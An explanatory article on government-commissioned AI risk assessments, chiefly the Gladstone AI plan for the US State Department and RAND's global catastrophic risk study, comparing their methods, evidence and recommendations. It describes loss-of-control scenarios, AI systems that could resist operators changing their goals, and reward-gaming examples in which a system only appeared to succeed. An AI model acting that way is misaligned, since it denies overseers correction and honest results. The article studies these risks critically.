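# Government-commissioned assessments of AI risk: what they claim and how they are produced

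## What is a government-commissioned assessment of AI risk, and who produces one?

A government-commissioned assessment of AI risk is a document that a state orders, pays for or writes itself to learn how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence might be. Most of the well-known examples date from 2024 or later, and their ties to government vary considerably.

A government-commissioned report is one that a government orders or pays for, and its views belong to its authors unless the government adopts them. In February 2024, for instance, a company called Gladstone AI finished an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) urged the United States to set up a new agency with the power to license AI development, but they stated on the first page that their views did not reflect those of the State Department or the US government.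 The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July of that year, could also fairly be called a government report, but it gives the government's own view of how likely a wide range of national emergencies are and how much harm they would do.

### The basic terms

Nearly all of these documents use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its impact. For example, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an asteroid about 30 metres across, enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth roughly once a century. It estimated that one about 3 kilometres across, which would devastate the whole globe, hits once in ten million years. A planner has to weigh both likelihood and impact, since the larger asteroid would do far more damage but is far less likely to hit. These estimates are possible because past impacts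 left traces in rocks and astronomers can observe the asteroids still out there. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, which is a large part of why AI risk is hard to assess.

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents (agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for their users). Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier AI when an assessment's writers stopped collecting evidence may no longer count by the time people read the assessment.

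Assessments usually sort the dangers into misuse, malfunction and wider social effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts fraud, manipulation, cyber attack and help with biological or chemical weapons under misuse. Malfunction covers both ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control. The third group, "systemic risks", includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from highly capable models.

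Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Harris and colleagues describe a future system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Bengio and colleagues also describe a "passive" version, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they are no longer in control, without any system escaping. It matters which version an assessment is about, because someone who thinks the escape scenario is far-fetched might still take the passive one seriously.

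The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. In their plan, Harris and colleagues use "catastrophic risks" more broadly, to cover both.

### Six kinds of assessment

The Gladstone plan is a consultant's report, for which a department hired outsiders to investigate and advise. A legislature can also require an assessment by law. The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then asked a federally funded research centre to carry out the assessment it required. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs the centre for the department. Willis and colleagues wrote the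 report, which covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

A national risk register compares different kinds of emergencies on one scale so that people can plan for them. The British register of July 2026 is the public version of an internal assessment. In an intelligence estimate, a country's intelligence agencies set out what they think its adversaries may do and what other dangers it may face. The American example is the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published that March by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads it as treating AI and quantum computing as central to national security.

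The remaining two kinds are newer. One is direct testing of AI models by institutes that some governments now run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sums up two years of such tests on more than 30 systems, the latest from October 2025. The other is the international expert review, in which scientists from many countries read the research and try to state what it supports. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair one after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The report's second full edition came out in February 2026.

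| Kind | Example | Who orders it | Who writes it | Evidence | Time span | Probabilities | Policy advice | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant's report | Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | US State Department | A private company | Conversations with over 200 people, plus published sources | Actions for the next 1–3 years and for 4 years onward | No figure for the danger in its summary | Yes, detailed | The authors' plan, with a disclaimer |
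| Assessment required by law | Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Congress, through two federal bodies | A RAND-run research centre | Unclassified literature | 30 years | For some hazards, not for AI | Yes, in general terms | The full study, with a disclaimer |
| National risk register | UK government, July 2026 | UK government | Government departments, with expert challenge | Official assessments and expert evidence | 2 or 5 years | Yes, in bands | No, though its guide suggests preparations | An external version without some sensitive risks |
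| Intelligence estimate | ODNI, March 2026 | Congress, every year | The intelligence agencies | Secret and open intelligence | Renewed yearly | Mostly in words such as "likely" | By convention, no | An unclassified version |
| State institute's test report | UK AI Security Institute, models to October 2025 | UK government | The institute's own staff | Its own tests | Looks back to 2022 | Success rates on tasks, not chances of harm | No, it aims to inform | Combined results, without details of high-risk tests |
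| International expert review | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Governments at the 2023 summit | Independent researchers | Published research | Today, with scenarios to 2030 | Scenarios and some capability forecasts | No | The full review |

Outside authors give the most policy advice, and their documents carry disclaimers. Governments writing in their own name mostly describe the danger without recommending policy, perhaps because a state that published recommendations to itself would have to explain any it did not follow. The international review is an exception because its authors are independent but may not recommend policy. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set that rule before the first edition. The rule probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate experts to the same panel.

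Some documents from other countries fit this scheme only loosely. The Dutch data protection authority, a regulator, has written and published a recurring report on the risks of AI and algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023. The report gives far more space to everyday harms to citizens than to extinction. In September 2024, a national standards committee for cybersecurity released China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's first version separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use and matched them with countermeasures, so it is closer to guidance for developers than to an estimate of how likely those risks are. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose work Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement with their own.

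### How an assessment gets made

These documents differ, but they go through much the same steps: mandate, scope, evidence, judgement, review, clearance and publication. Someone makes a choice at each step that can change the result, often before any expert has looked at AI.

The mandate sets who is asking, what they want to know and what period the assessment covers. The American law requires an assessment covering the next 30 years, made in coordination with a long list of officials, from the national security adviser to the head of NASA. The British register covers a much shorter period. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and only two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster.

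The period over which a risk is assessed can change its likelihood rating. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years. Its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 2% over two years, 4.9% over five and 26% over thirty. On the British scale of likelihood, the event would fall in the middle band (1–5%) over two or five years and in the top band (above 25%) over thirty, even though its annual chance is the same.

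An assessment's authors decide which risks to leave out. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, because they had decided to leave those problems to others, not because the problems had eased. Willis and colleagues also narrowed the scope of the American assessment. The statute lists threats from "emerging technologies" in general among its examples, but they gave a chapter to only one of these technologies, AI, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

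A government can also split AI risk between documents. In Britain the public register is mainly for acute risks, meaning discrete events such as an attack or a flood that need an emergency response. AI counts as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears down security, the economy or way of life, and belongs with the 26 risks in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The science and technology department keeps a separate register for AI alone. The security minister, Jarvis (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that this register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The lack of a loss-of-control entry in the public register therefore reflects how the British state files its risks, and is little evidence that the government isn't worried about loss of control.

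How an assessment's authors collect evidence determines what they can learn. Willis and colleagues ran keyword searches through research databases and read only unclassified, nonsensitive literature, so they could not draw on anything known only to intelligence agencies or AI companies. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months talking to people in government, cloud computing firms, safety organisations and AI companies. Such conversations can reveal unpublished information, but the findings depend on who agreed to talk and are hard for outsiders to check. The UK AI Security Institute avoids these problems by running its own tests, usually ten times per task and model. However, the tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact, and the institute acknowledges that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

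The cut-off date for evidence also matters, because AI changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 for a review that appeared two months later, which is quick for this kind of review. For someone reading it in the autumn of 2026, even its newest evidence is almost a year old.

Judgement is the step at which somebody turns evidence into a rating or a conclusion. An internal document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes this step under an earlier version of the British method. Officials first agreed on a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. The Cabinet Office unit in charge then sent departments a spreadsheet with guidance, and they filled in the scenario's likelihood and effects. Expert groups on subjects from cyber attack to human behaviour informed the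 departments. The choice of scenario determined much of the rating before anyone entered a number, since a milder version of the same threat would usually score as more likely and less harmful.

An assessment can have anywhere from two reviewers to several hundred. Willis and colleagues thank two named peer reviewers. Drafts of the international review went to a panel of government nominees, senior scientists, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies know the systems best, but they also have an interest in how the findings are presented. Reviewers' power to require changes matters most. Reviewers of the international review didn't have that power, because the writers took up comments "where appropriate", but they did influence the text. Ireland objected to the treatment of human rights in early drafts of the 2025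 edition, and the team then addressed the point, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*.

Before release, somebody with authority has to clear the text and decide what to remove. The 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* was the first to draw directly on the classified national assessment, which made it more open than earlier editions. Even so, according to the 2026 guide, some highly sensitive areas are not published or individually listed. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. These precautions are reasonable, but they often leave outside readers unable to tell whether a missing risk is small, unexamined or secret.

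Finally, assessments differ in who they are written for and how often they are published. The British register is for people who plan for emergencies, including businesses and charities. The American statutory report goes to four committees of Congress, and the U.S. Code requires a new one only every ten years. That is often enough for supervolcanoes but looks far too slow for AI. Using data up to mid-2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would double about fifteen times between reports to Congress, though the institute warns against reading its results as a forecast, and the pace could well change.

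## What did the report commissioned by the US State Department claim, and on what evidence?

The plan that Harris and colleagues wrote for the State Department grew out of briefings. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had founded an AI start-up, became worried about the technology when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and they began briefing US officials the following year. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team's job. Late in 2021 the brothers found an office that would take it on, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already worked on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide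 whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The brothers, who had already told the bureau that AI might be dangerous, won the contract through Gladstone AI, a four-person firm they had founded with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

TIME reported, citing public records, that the contract was worth $250,000 and dated from November 2022. Gladstone gave the date as October in a statement quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. The difference may just reflect the time between the call for bids and the signing of the contract. Gladstone submitted a survey of the technology and its dangers in November 2023 and the plan in February 2024. The plan became public on 11 March. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the plan, and repeated the disclaimer on its first page, Egan reports in *AI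 could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

### From competition to catastrophe

The argument starts from how developers improve their models. Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) reported in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and that larger models were consistently more capable. They added that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at the next size or list all the abilities of an existing model. A developer might therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous.

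The authors argued that competition makes this worse. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that they meant or expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade. AGI here means a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profit, each company has a strong reason to hurry and little immediate financial reason to spend on security. The authors acknowledged that some companies invest in safety out of genuine concern.

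The argument then splits into two routes to catastrophe. The first is weaponisation, or using a model to attack. The survey's examples include cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, mass disinformation, drone swarms and the design of biological or chemical weapons. No system at the time could fully carry out such attacks, as VentureBeat noted in its account of the plan, but the authors saw early signs of progress. An attacker could steal, buy or download a model instead of building one, then fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) for a few hundred dollars.

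The second route is loss of control, which the survey traces to two technical problems. The first, which it calls outer alignment, is that developers cannot write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it to score well on a measurable substitute. OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in the wrong direction, smashing into things to collect points, because that scored higher than finishing the race. In another experiment, people scored a simulated robot hand on whether it had grabbed a ball. The system learned to put the hand between the ball and the viewer, so that it only appeared to grab the ball.

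Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to learn the goal it was trained on, assuming developers could specify the right one. Researchers trained a system to reach a coin in a game called CoinRun. The coin always sat in the same place, so nobody could have told during training whether the system had learned to reach the coin or to go to that place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

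Neither game is dangerous. The argument for danger depends on the further claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing its goal. If so, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist its operators, even without malice or human-like drives. According to the report, nobody knows how capable a system must be before this behaviour starts.

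The survey also covers accidents, attacks on AI systems and the gradual handover of economic decisions to machines, but it gives several reasons for concentrating on weaponisation and alignment failure. It says that mild forms of both were already happening and that measures against them would reduce the other risks too. The last reason, which concerns diplomacy and not the size of the danger, is that alignment would give rival countries a shared interest in caution, whereas weaponisation encourages an arms race.

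The comparison with weapons of mass destruction rests partly on the scale of possible harm and partly on how AI spreads. The authors thought AI was in one respect harder to control than other such weapons, because anyone who has a trained model can cheaply turn it into several different dangerous tools. Publishing a model is also irreversible. But the evidence of harm is much weaker for AI. After 1945 everybody knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, whereas the survey acknowledges that the effects of weaponised AI had not yet been catastrophic.

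### Published work, private conversations and inference

The survey cites more than 170 works, but its claims vary a lot in how far a reader can check them.

| Claim | What the authors offer in support | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows about fourfold a year | Data from the research group Epoch AI | The data |
| AI systems exploit badly specified goals | Published experiments in games and simulations | The experiments, though not whether they carry over to far more capable systems |
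| AGI may arrive within about five years | Statements by company leaders and researchers, and trends in computing power | That people said so |
| Company lawyers stop researchers from mentioning catastrophic risk in papers | Unnamed researchers | Nothing |
| Some hedge funds are probably developing advanced AI | Inference from their staff, money and incentives, plus unnamed researchers on recruitment | The reasoning only |
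| Many leading laboratories could not stop a determined theft by a state | The authors' own judgement | Nothing |

The experiments are the strongest evidence, but the authors sometimes conclude more from them than they show. They call the coin game an instance of a "universal trend", which one game cannot establish. On power-seeking, they cite *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, a mathematical paper by Turner and others whose title states its main result. An optimal policy is the best possible way of pursuing a given goal. Real AI systems are trained imperfectly and need not follow optimal policies, so the result makes the worry more reasonable but doesn't show that any actual system will seek power.

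Some claims about opinion also go further than their references. The survey describes a consensus among the three leading laboratories that current training methods create significant risks of alignment failure. It cites two references for this, but elsewhere it cites the same two for the positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google DeepMind. Of the fourteen references in the plan's executive summary, one is a research paper (Turner's), two are to the authors' own survey, and the other eleven are company documents, congressional testimony, press articles and a tweet. These eleven are decent evidence of what people in the industry were saying, and several are somewhat more credible because those people were warning about their own products, but they are weak evidence of what future systems will do. The authors partly conceded this in the full plan, writing that companies which forecast AGI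 within a few years may have reasons to exaggerate.

They made a larger concession about loss of control. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, quotes their statement that "there is no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI system will behave dangerously. They added that there is no such evidence that it will behave safely either. They relied instead on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach they said had "significant limitations". Krietzberg objected that the plan asserts that supporting evidence exists without exploring it. That objection to the plan is fair, but the survey describes some of the evidence, so it is a better place to start when judging the case for loss of control.

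The authors mark some inferences with "we assess", a phrase intelligence agencies also use. They assess that many laboratories could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a state. They may well be right, but they give no source and do not say what they examined. Their main forecast, made in November 2023, was that within three years AI systems would "very likely" show at least some of a list of abilities that included catastrophic malware attacks, help with designing bioweapons and the direction of swarms of autonomous agents. They based this on the success of scaling and on what systems could already do, but did not say what probability "very likely" stood for or how to test whether the forecast had come true.

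### What more than 200 conversations can show

Most of the press coverage cited the number of interviews, but the executive summary does not break that number down by type of organisation, so readers cannot tell how many of the interviewees worked at the leading laboratories.

In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview published after the report's release, Jeremie Harris explained how he and his colleagues chose whom to consult. He said they already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them personally. They then tried to reach every important group with informed views, including people sceptical about AI risk. At the laboratories, they talked to executives and to staff working on policy, safety and capabilities. They also visited universities in the United States and Britain, and held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried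 to find faults in their analysis and recommendations.

Choosing interviewees this way favours people the authors already knew, so it cannot show how common a view is. The interviewees included sceptics, but the executive summary does not say how many people held each view, nor does it describe a fixed set of questions or a rule for selecting interviewees.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the full plan section by section in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He already shared most of the authors' worries, but he found their case that laboratories were unprepared for loss of control unconvincing. The authors supported it with stories from three insiders, including one about a laboratory that tested new autonomous agents without any monitoring. Mowshowitz pointed out that a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried people out of about 200, and that three would not be so bad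 if the other 197 thought things were fine. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their own laboratory was unprepared.

Anonymity adds to the difficulty. Egan quotes one person at a well-known laboratory who told the authors that the open release of a particular next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". The reader does not learn which model this was, what the person's job was or whether any colleague agreed, and the laboratory cannot respond because it is not named. The Washington Times (2024) published another anonymous account, in which a laboratory's security official showed little understanding of the threat of Chinese technology theft. An insider told Edouard Harris about the official's conversation with an AI worker, and Harris told the newspaper.

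There are good reasons for hiding names. If company lawyers really do keep researchers from writing about catastrophic risk, few researchers would talk on the record. But the claim about the lawyers also comes from unnamed people, so an outsider can't use it to judge how much anonymity was necessary. The report could have protected its sources and still included the list of questions, the number of people from each type of organisation and a tally of the answers. As they stand, the interviews are good reason for a government to inspect the laboratories, using legal powers that a four-person firm lacks.

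### The estimates for 2024

In these conversations, the authors asked technical experts at leading laboratories for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The estimates in the plan ranged from 4% to 20%, according to both Egan and Krietzberg. Egan reports that the authors warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

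The warning was needed, since one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people and that the 20% was something of an outlier, as Krietzberg reports. He added that those working on the most advanced systems always gave the higher numbers. This could mean that the best-informed people were the most worried, or that people who are impressed by a technology are more likely to work on its most advanced versions. The group was too small to tell which explanation is right.

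The question was also vague. Mowshowitz asked whether an AI campaign that swung the presidential election would count, since that too would have irreversible global effects. He thought the answer might be near the low end of the range by Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic", roughly a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, but he would have called the same numbers crazy for existential risk in a single year. Respondents who had something like Anthropic's definition in mind would have been answering a different question from those who were thinking of something close to extinction. The range is therefore of little use for estimating the probability of any particular event, and the lack of an obvious case in 2024 does little to test it.

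### Five lines of effort

The plan groups its recommendations into five "lines of effort". The first consists of emergency measures for the executive branch, because the authors feared that events would move faster than ordinary policymaking. The government would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers and create a task force to oversee them. It would also tighten controls on the supply chain, especially on specialised chips. TIME reports that the authors suggested making export licences conditional on the chips having technology that would let the government see whether buyers were using them for large training runs.

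Understanding of AI varied greatly across the government, so the second line of effort covers training for officials, a system of warning signs, and contingency plans. The third would fund safety research and technical standards, because the authors thought investment in capabilities was outpacing investment in safeguards.

The fourth line would need Congress to act. Because interim rules might not be enough or might lack a firm legal basis, the report proposed a permanent regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licences. Developers would also face civil and criminal liability. Mowshowitz describes emergency powers that would let the regulator suspend a licence or order a general moratorium, with a right for companies to sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. The fifth line would extend the system abroad through a treaty,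 an international agency to monitor compliance and joint control of the chip supply chain. It is meant to prevent an arms race, and without it the strictest American rules could push development to other countries.

The proposed licensing system depends on compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers would need permission to train a model above one threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The report argues that a ceiling might calm the race between developers. The agency could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety built up, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. In the example that Mowshowitz describes, Tier 2 begins at 10²³ operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 model that scored 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, would also count as Tier 3. According to the report, a leak of a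 Tier 3 model could do significant harm to national security, and Tier 4 models are too risky to develop for the time being.

Mowshowitz used an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. That estimate puts the model in the forbidden tier, but TIME described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4's level. OpenAI had released little about how it trained the model, which may explain the difference.

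Harris and colleagues proposed choosing thresholds by working backwards from the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the state of the art. Their example aims at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how strict this is. Training a model that needs *C* operations takes *C*/*R* seconds on hardware that performs *R* operations per second. If *C* is 2.1 × 10²⁵ and training takes 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, *R* is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Around 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that rate at their full rated speed. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so the actor would need more chips than this, but according to the survey companies were already training their best models on 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

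The main weakness of any limit on compute is that better algorithms reduce *C*. To address this, the report suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. It acknowledged that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

They also wanted the authorities to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The survey cites experiments in which people easily removed the safety training from published models, and one in which this happened by accident, using less than a dollar's worth of computing.

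### Objections and answers

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" around AI but also many real threats. He doubted that AGI was close and wanted more attention to biased algorithms, deepfakes and other present harms. But he liked the proposals on supply-chain security and thought the five lines of effort contained good ideas. As his view shows, someone can doubt the plan's forecast of AGI and still accept much of its policy, since stolen models and cyber attacks don't depend on AGI. In response to the complaint about present harms, the authors said that governments can and should deal with both these and future risks.

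Mowshowitz, by contrast, accepted the danger and thought the plan underrated it in one way, because it treats loss of control only as a technical failure. He thought people might also hand over control deliberately, since companies that let AI make their decisions would beat those that didn't. The survey discusses this possibility before setting it aside. He also complained that the plan never addresses what he considered the best argument against regulation, which is that governments regulate badly and rules often end up serving the largest companies.

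Mowshowitz found the thresholds far too low and thought the lowest realistic level for an outright ban was 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the example of 10²⁵. Edouard Harris replied that all the numbers illustrated a method and none was a recommendation, because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that authors should pick examples they would be willing to adopt. He has a point, since bans above 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ are very different policies, and it is hard to say whether one supports the plan without knowing which it would include.

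Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a ban on large training runs without some outside shock. Existing policy used compute thresholds to require more transparency, not to forbid training. He also asked whether a ban on publishing model weights would just drive open-source developers to Europe. Mowshowitz raised a similar problem, that China would have little reason to sign a treaty that left the United States and its allies in control of the chips.

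On competitiveness, the authors replied that most American AI work would fall below the thresholds, and that better security would help American companies by making their models harder to steal. Egan reports that they also acknowledged in the plan that regulation could prove harmful if AI developed more slowly than expected. Edouard Harris told TIME that the recommendation on open models was "extremely challenging" to make and that they had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. The authors said they were swayed by how easily and cheaply users can remove a model's safety guardrails once they have its weights. Harris added that nobody can take back a published model, even if it looked safe at first.

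## What did the US assessment of global catastrophic risk say about AI?

RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a second American assessment, was required by Congress and came out in October, seven months after the Gladstone plan. Willis and colleagues covered AI as one of six hazards and were much less alarmed about it than Harris and colleagues had been in the Gladstone plan. They gave no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe and found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years.

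### What Congress asked for

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, noted in *Global Existential Risks* (2024) that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had support from both parties, and he thought the resulting assessment had reached some important conclusions. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the assessment. They must identify possible catastrophes, including very unlikely ones, and explain what makes each more or less likely. They must also say whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next decade and how the government could manage it better. The Act requires estimates of likelihood and consequences only where these are reasonably feasible and credible, so the researchers could leave out a number for AI and still do what Congress had asked.

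The Act requires the assessment to be followed by a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophic incident, as a supplement to the federal government's existing emergency plans. FEMA must then lead an exercise to test the strategy, and update it with lessons from the exercise.

The planning duty covers more than global catastrophes. The Act defines a catastrophic incident as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption "in an area". A long regional blackout might qualify, although it would not set back civilisation worldwide. The strategy could therefore cover an AI failure that caused such a blackout, even if the failure fell far short of the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk.

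### One set of questions for six hazards

The science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security sponsored the assessment. A small team assessed each hazard, with Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covering AI. Officials and academics advised on it, but the assessment was a review of existing literature, not a new survey of experts.

Each team answered the same questions: what processes could lead to a catastrophe, what its consequences would be, how good the evidence is, how the risk is likely to change over the next decade, and how it could be reduced. The teams sorted consequences into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes poor health and having little control over one's surroundings.

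The fourth category matters most for AI, because people could lose control over the decisions that shape their lives without anyone dying. Willis and colleagues also counted slow harms, such as AI spreading through critical infrastructure until civilisation gradually collapses. Alongside their other measures, they used a simpler test from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster office, which set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They pointed out, however, that cancer kills about 10 million people every year. Their broader approach covers more of what people fear from AI, but it makes it harder to say whether a given outcome counts as a catastrophe.

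### How AI could make other catastrophes worse

Unlike asteroids or nuclear weapons, AI has no physical effect of its own, so Willis and colleagues treated it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". This can happen through deliberate misuse, or when an AI system with influence over something important acts against what people want. The two routes in the Gladstone plan are similar.

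For the second way, they described several kinds of failure:

- A developer may give the system the wrong goal. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement show people more divisive posts, because those get more engagement.
- A system may fail on cases unlike its training data. In one study, programs that analyse faces misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.
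- An attacker may trick the system. Researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's vision system no longer recognised it.
- Users may not notice a mistake. A lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking it whether they were real.

These examples are good evidence that AI systems fail in ways their makers did not intend. None was a catastrophe, though, so the argument depends on what happens when similar systems control or inform something far more dangerous.

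The chapter's most developed example is nuclear war. Willis and colleagues thought it least likely that a badly designed system would launch a weapon by itself, and much more likely that AI would give a false warning of an incoming attack and a leader would retaliate. A government that trusted AI too much might also start a war on purpose, believing that its sensors and software could find all of an enemy's weapons and destroy them first. AI could increase the danger even if nobody connected it to nuclear weapons, for instance by helping an attacker break into the systems that command them.

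The worry about pandemics is that AI could help someone design a pathogen. In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and others changed drug discovery software to reward toxicity and used it to generate new molecules for chemical weapons. Urbina said that anyone with modest skills could repeat this with free tools. However, an attacker would still have to make the molecule, which is difficult. The experiment also involved chemicals rather than pathogens, so it is only indirect evidence about pandemics.

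The economic example is from 2012, when a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. Faster and more widespread AI could cause larger losses before anyone stepped in. Willis and colleagues thought that whether this became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the financial system was than on any revolutionary ability of AI. For the environment, they judged that AI was about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global catastrophe as people were to cause one themselves, "which seems high as it is".

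Such judgements show that the researchers did have views about likelihood. But they used words like "high" and "much likelier" without giving probability ranges for them, so two readers could easily disagree about how worried to be.

The researchers were most sceptical about AI taking over. They accepted that nobody could know how likely this was over a century, but they saw no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years. They called such scenarios "thought exercises" and wrote that, even if people lost control of a very capable system, it was unclear how the system would cause a global catastrophe.

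Willis and colleagues offer thin support for the 30-year claim, citing only an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the "emergent abilities" of language models are a mirage. A system might be dangerous without being conscious, and whether its abilities appear suddenly or gradually does not tell us how capable it will become. Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate is different from low probability. By the same logic, a lack of compelling evidence for a takeover is not evidence that one is unlikely.

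Harris and colleagues had also acknowledged that there was no direct evidence about how a future AGI would behave, and both groups cite the same robot-hand experiment. Harris and colleagues thought that theory and small experiments like this one were enough to justify emergency measures, whereas Willis and colleagues wanted evidence closer to the catastrophe. They disagree largely about how much evidence a government should have before it acts, so more experiments of this kind would not resolve the disagreement.

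### Why a volcano gets a number and AI does not

Estimates of the risk from natural hazards start from how often those hazards have occurred. A supereruption, the largest kind of volcanic eruption, throws out around 1,000 cubic kilometres of material and leaves sulphur in the ice of both Greenland and Antarctica. Jiamei Lin and others looked for matching layers of sulphur and found evidence of three supereruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. That is one every 17,000 years by simple division, though their own calculation gave one every 14,300 years.

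Willis and colleagues settled on about 15,000 years, which is an annual probability of 1/15,000, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. If that probability stays the same, the chance of at least one supereruption during the 30 years the Act covers is

1 − (1 − 1/15,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

This is far from exact. Estimates of the average gap based on rock deposits run as high as 714,000 years, depending on how researchers allow for deposits that are lost or undiscovered. A recent estimate of 17,000 years has a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. But across that interval, the chance over 30 years only varies from about 0.06% to 0.6%, which is precise enough for a planner to use.

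Astronomers have found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that could hit the Earth, and none of them poses a risk for the next century or so.

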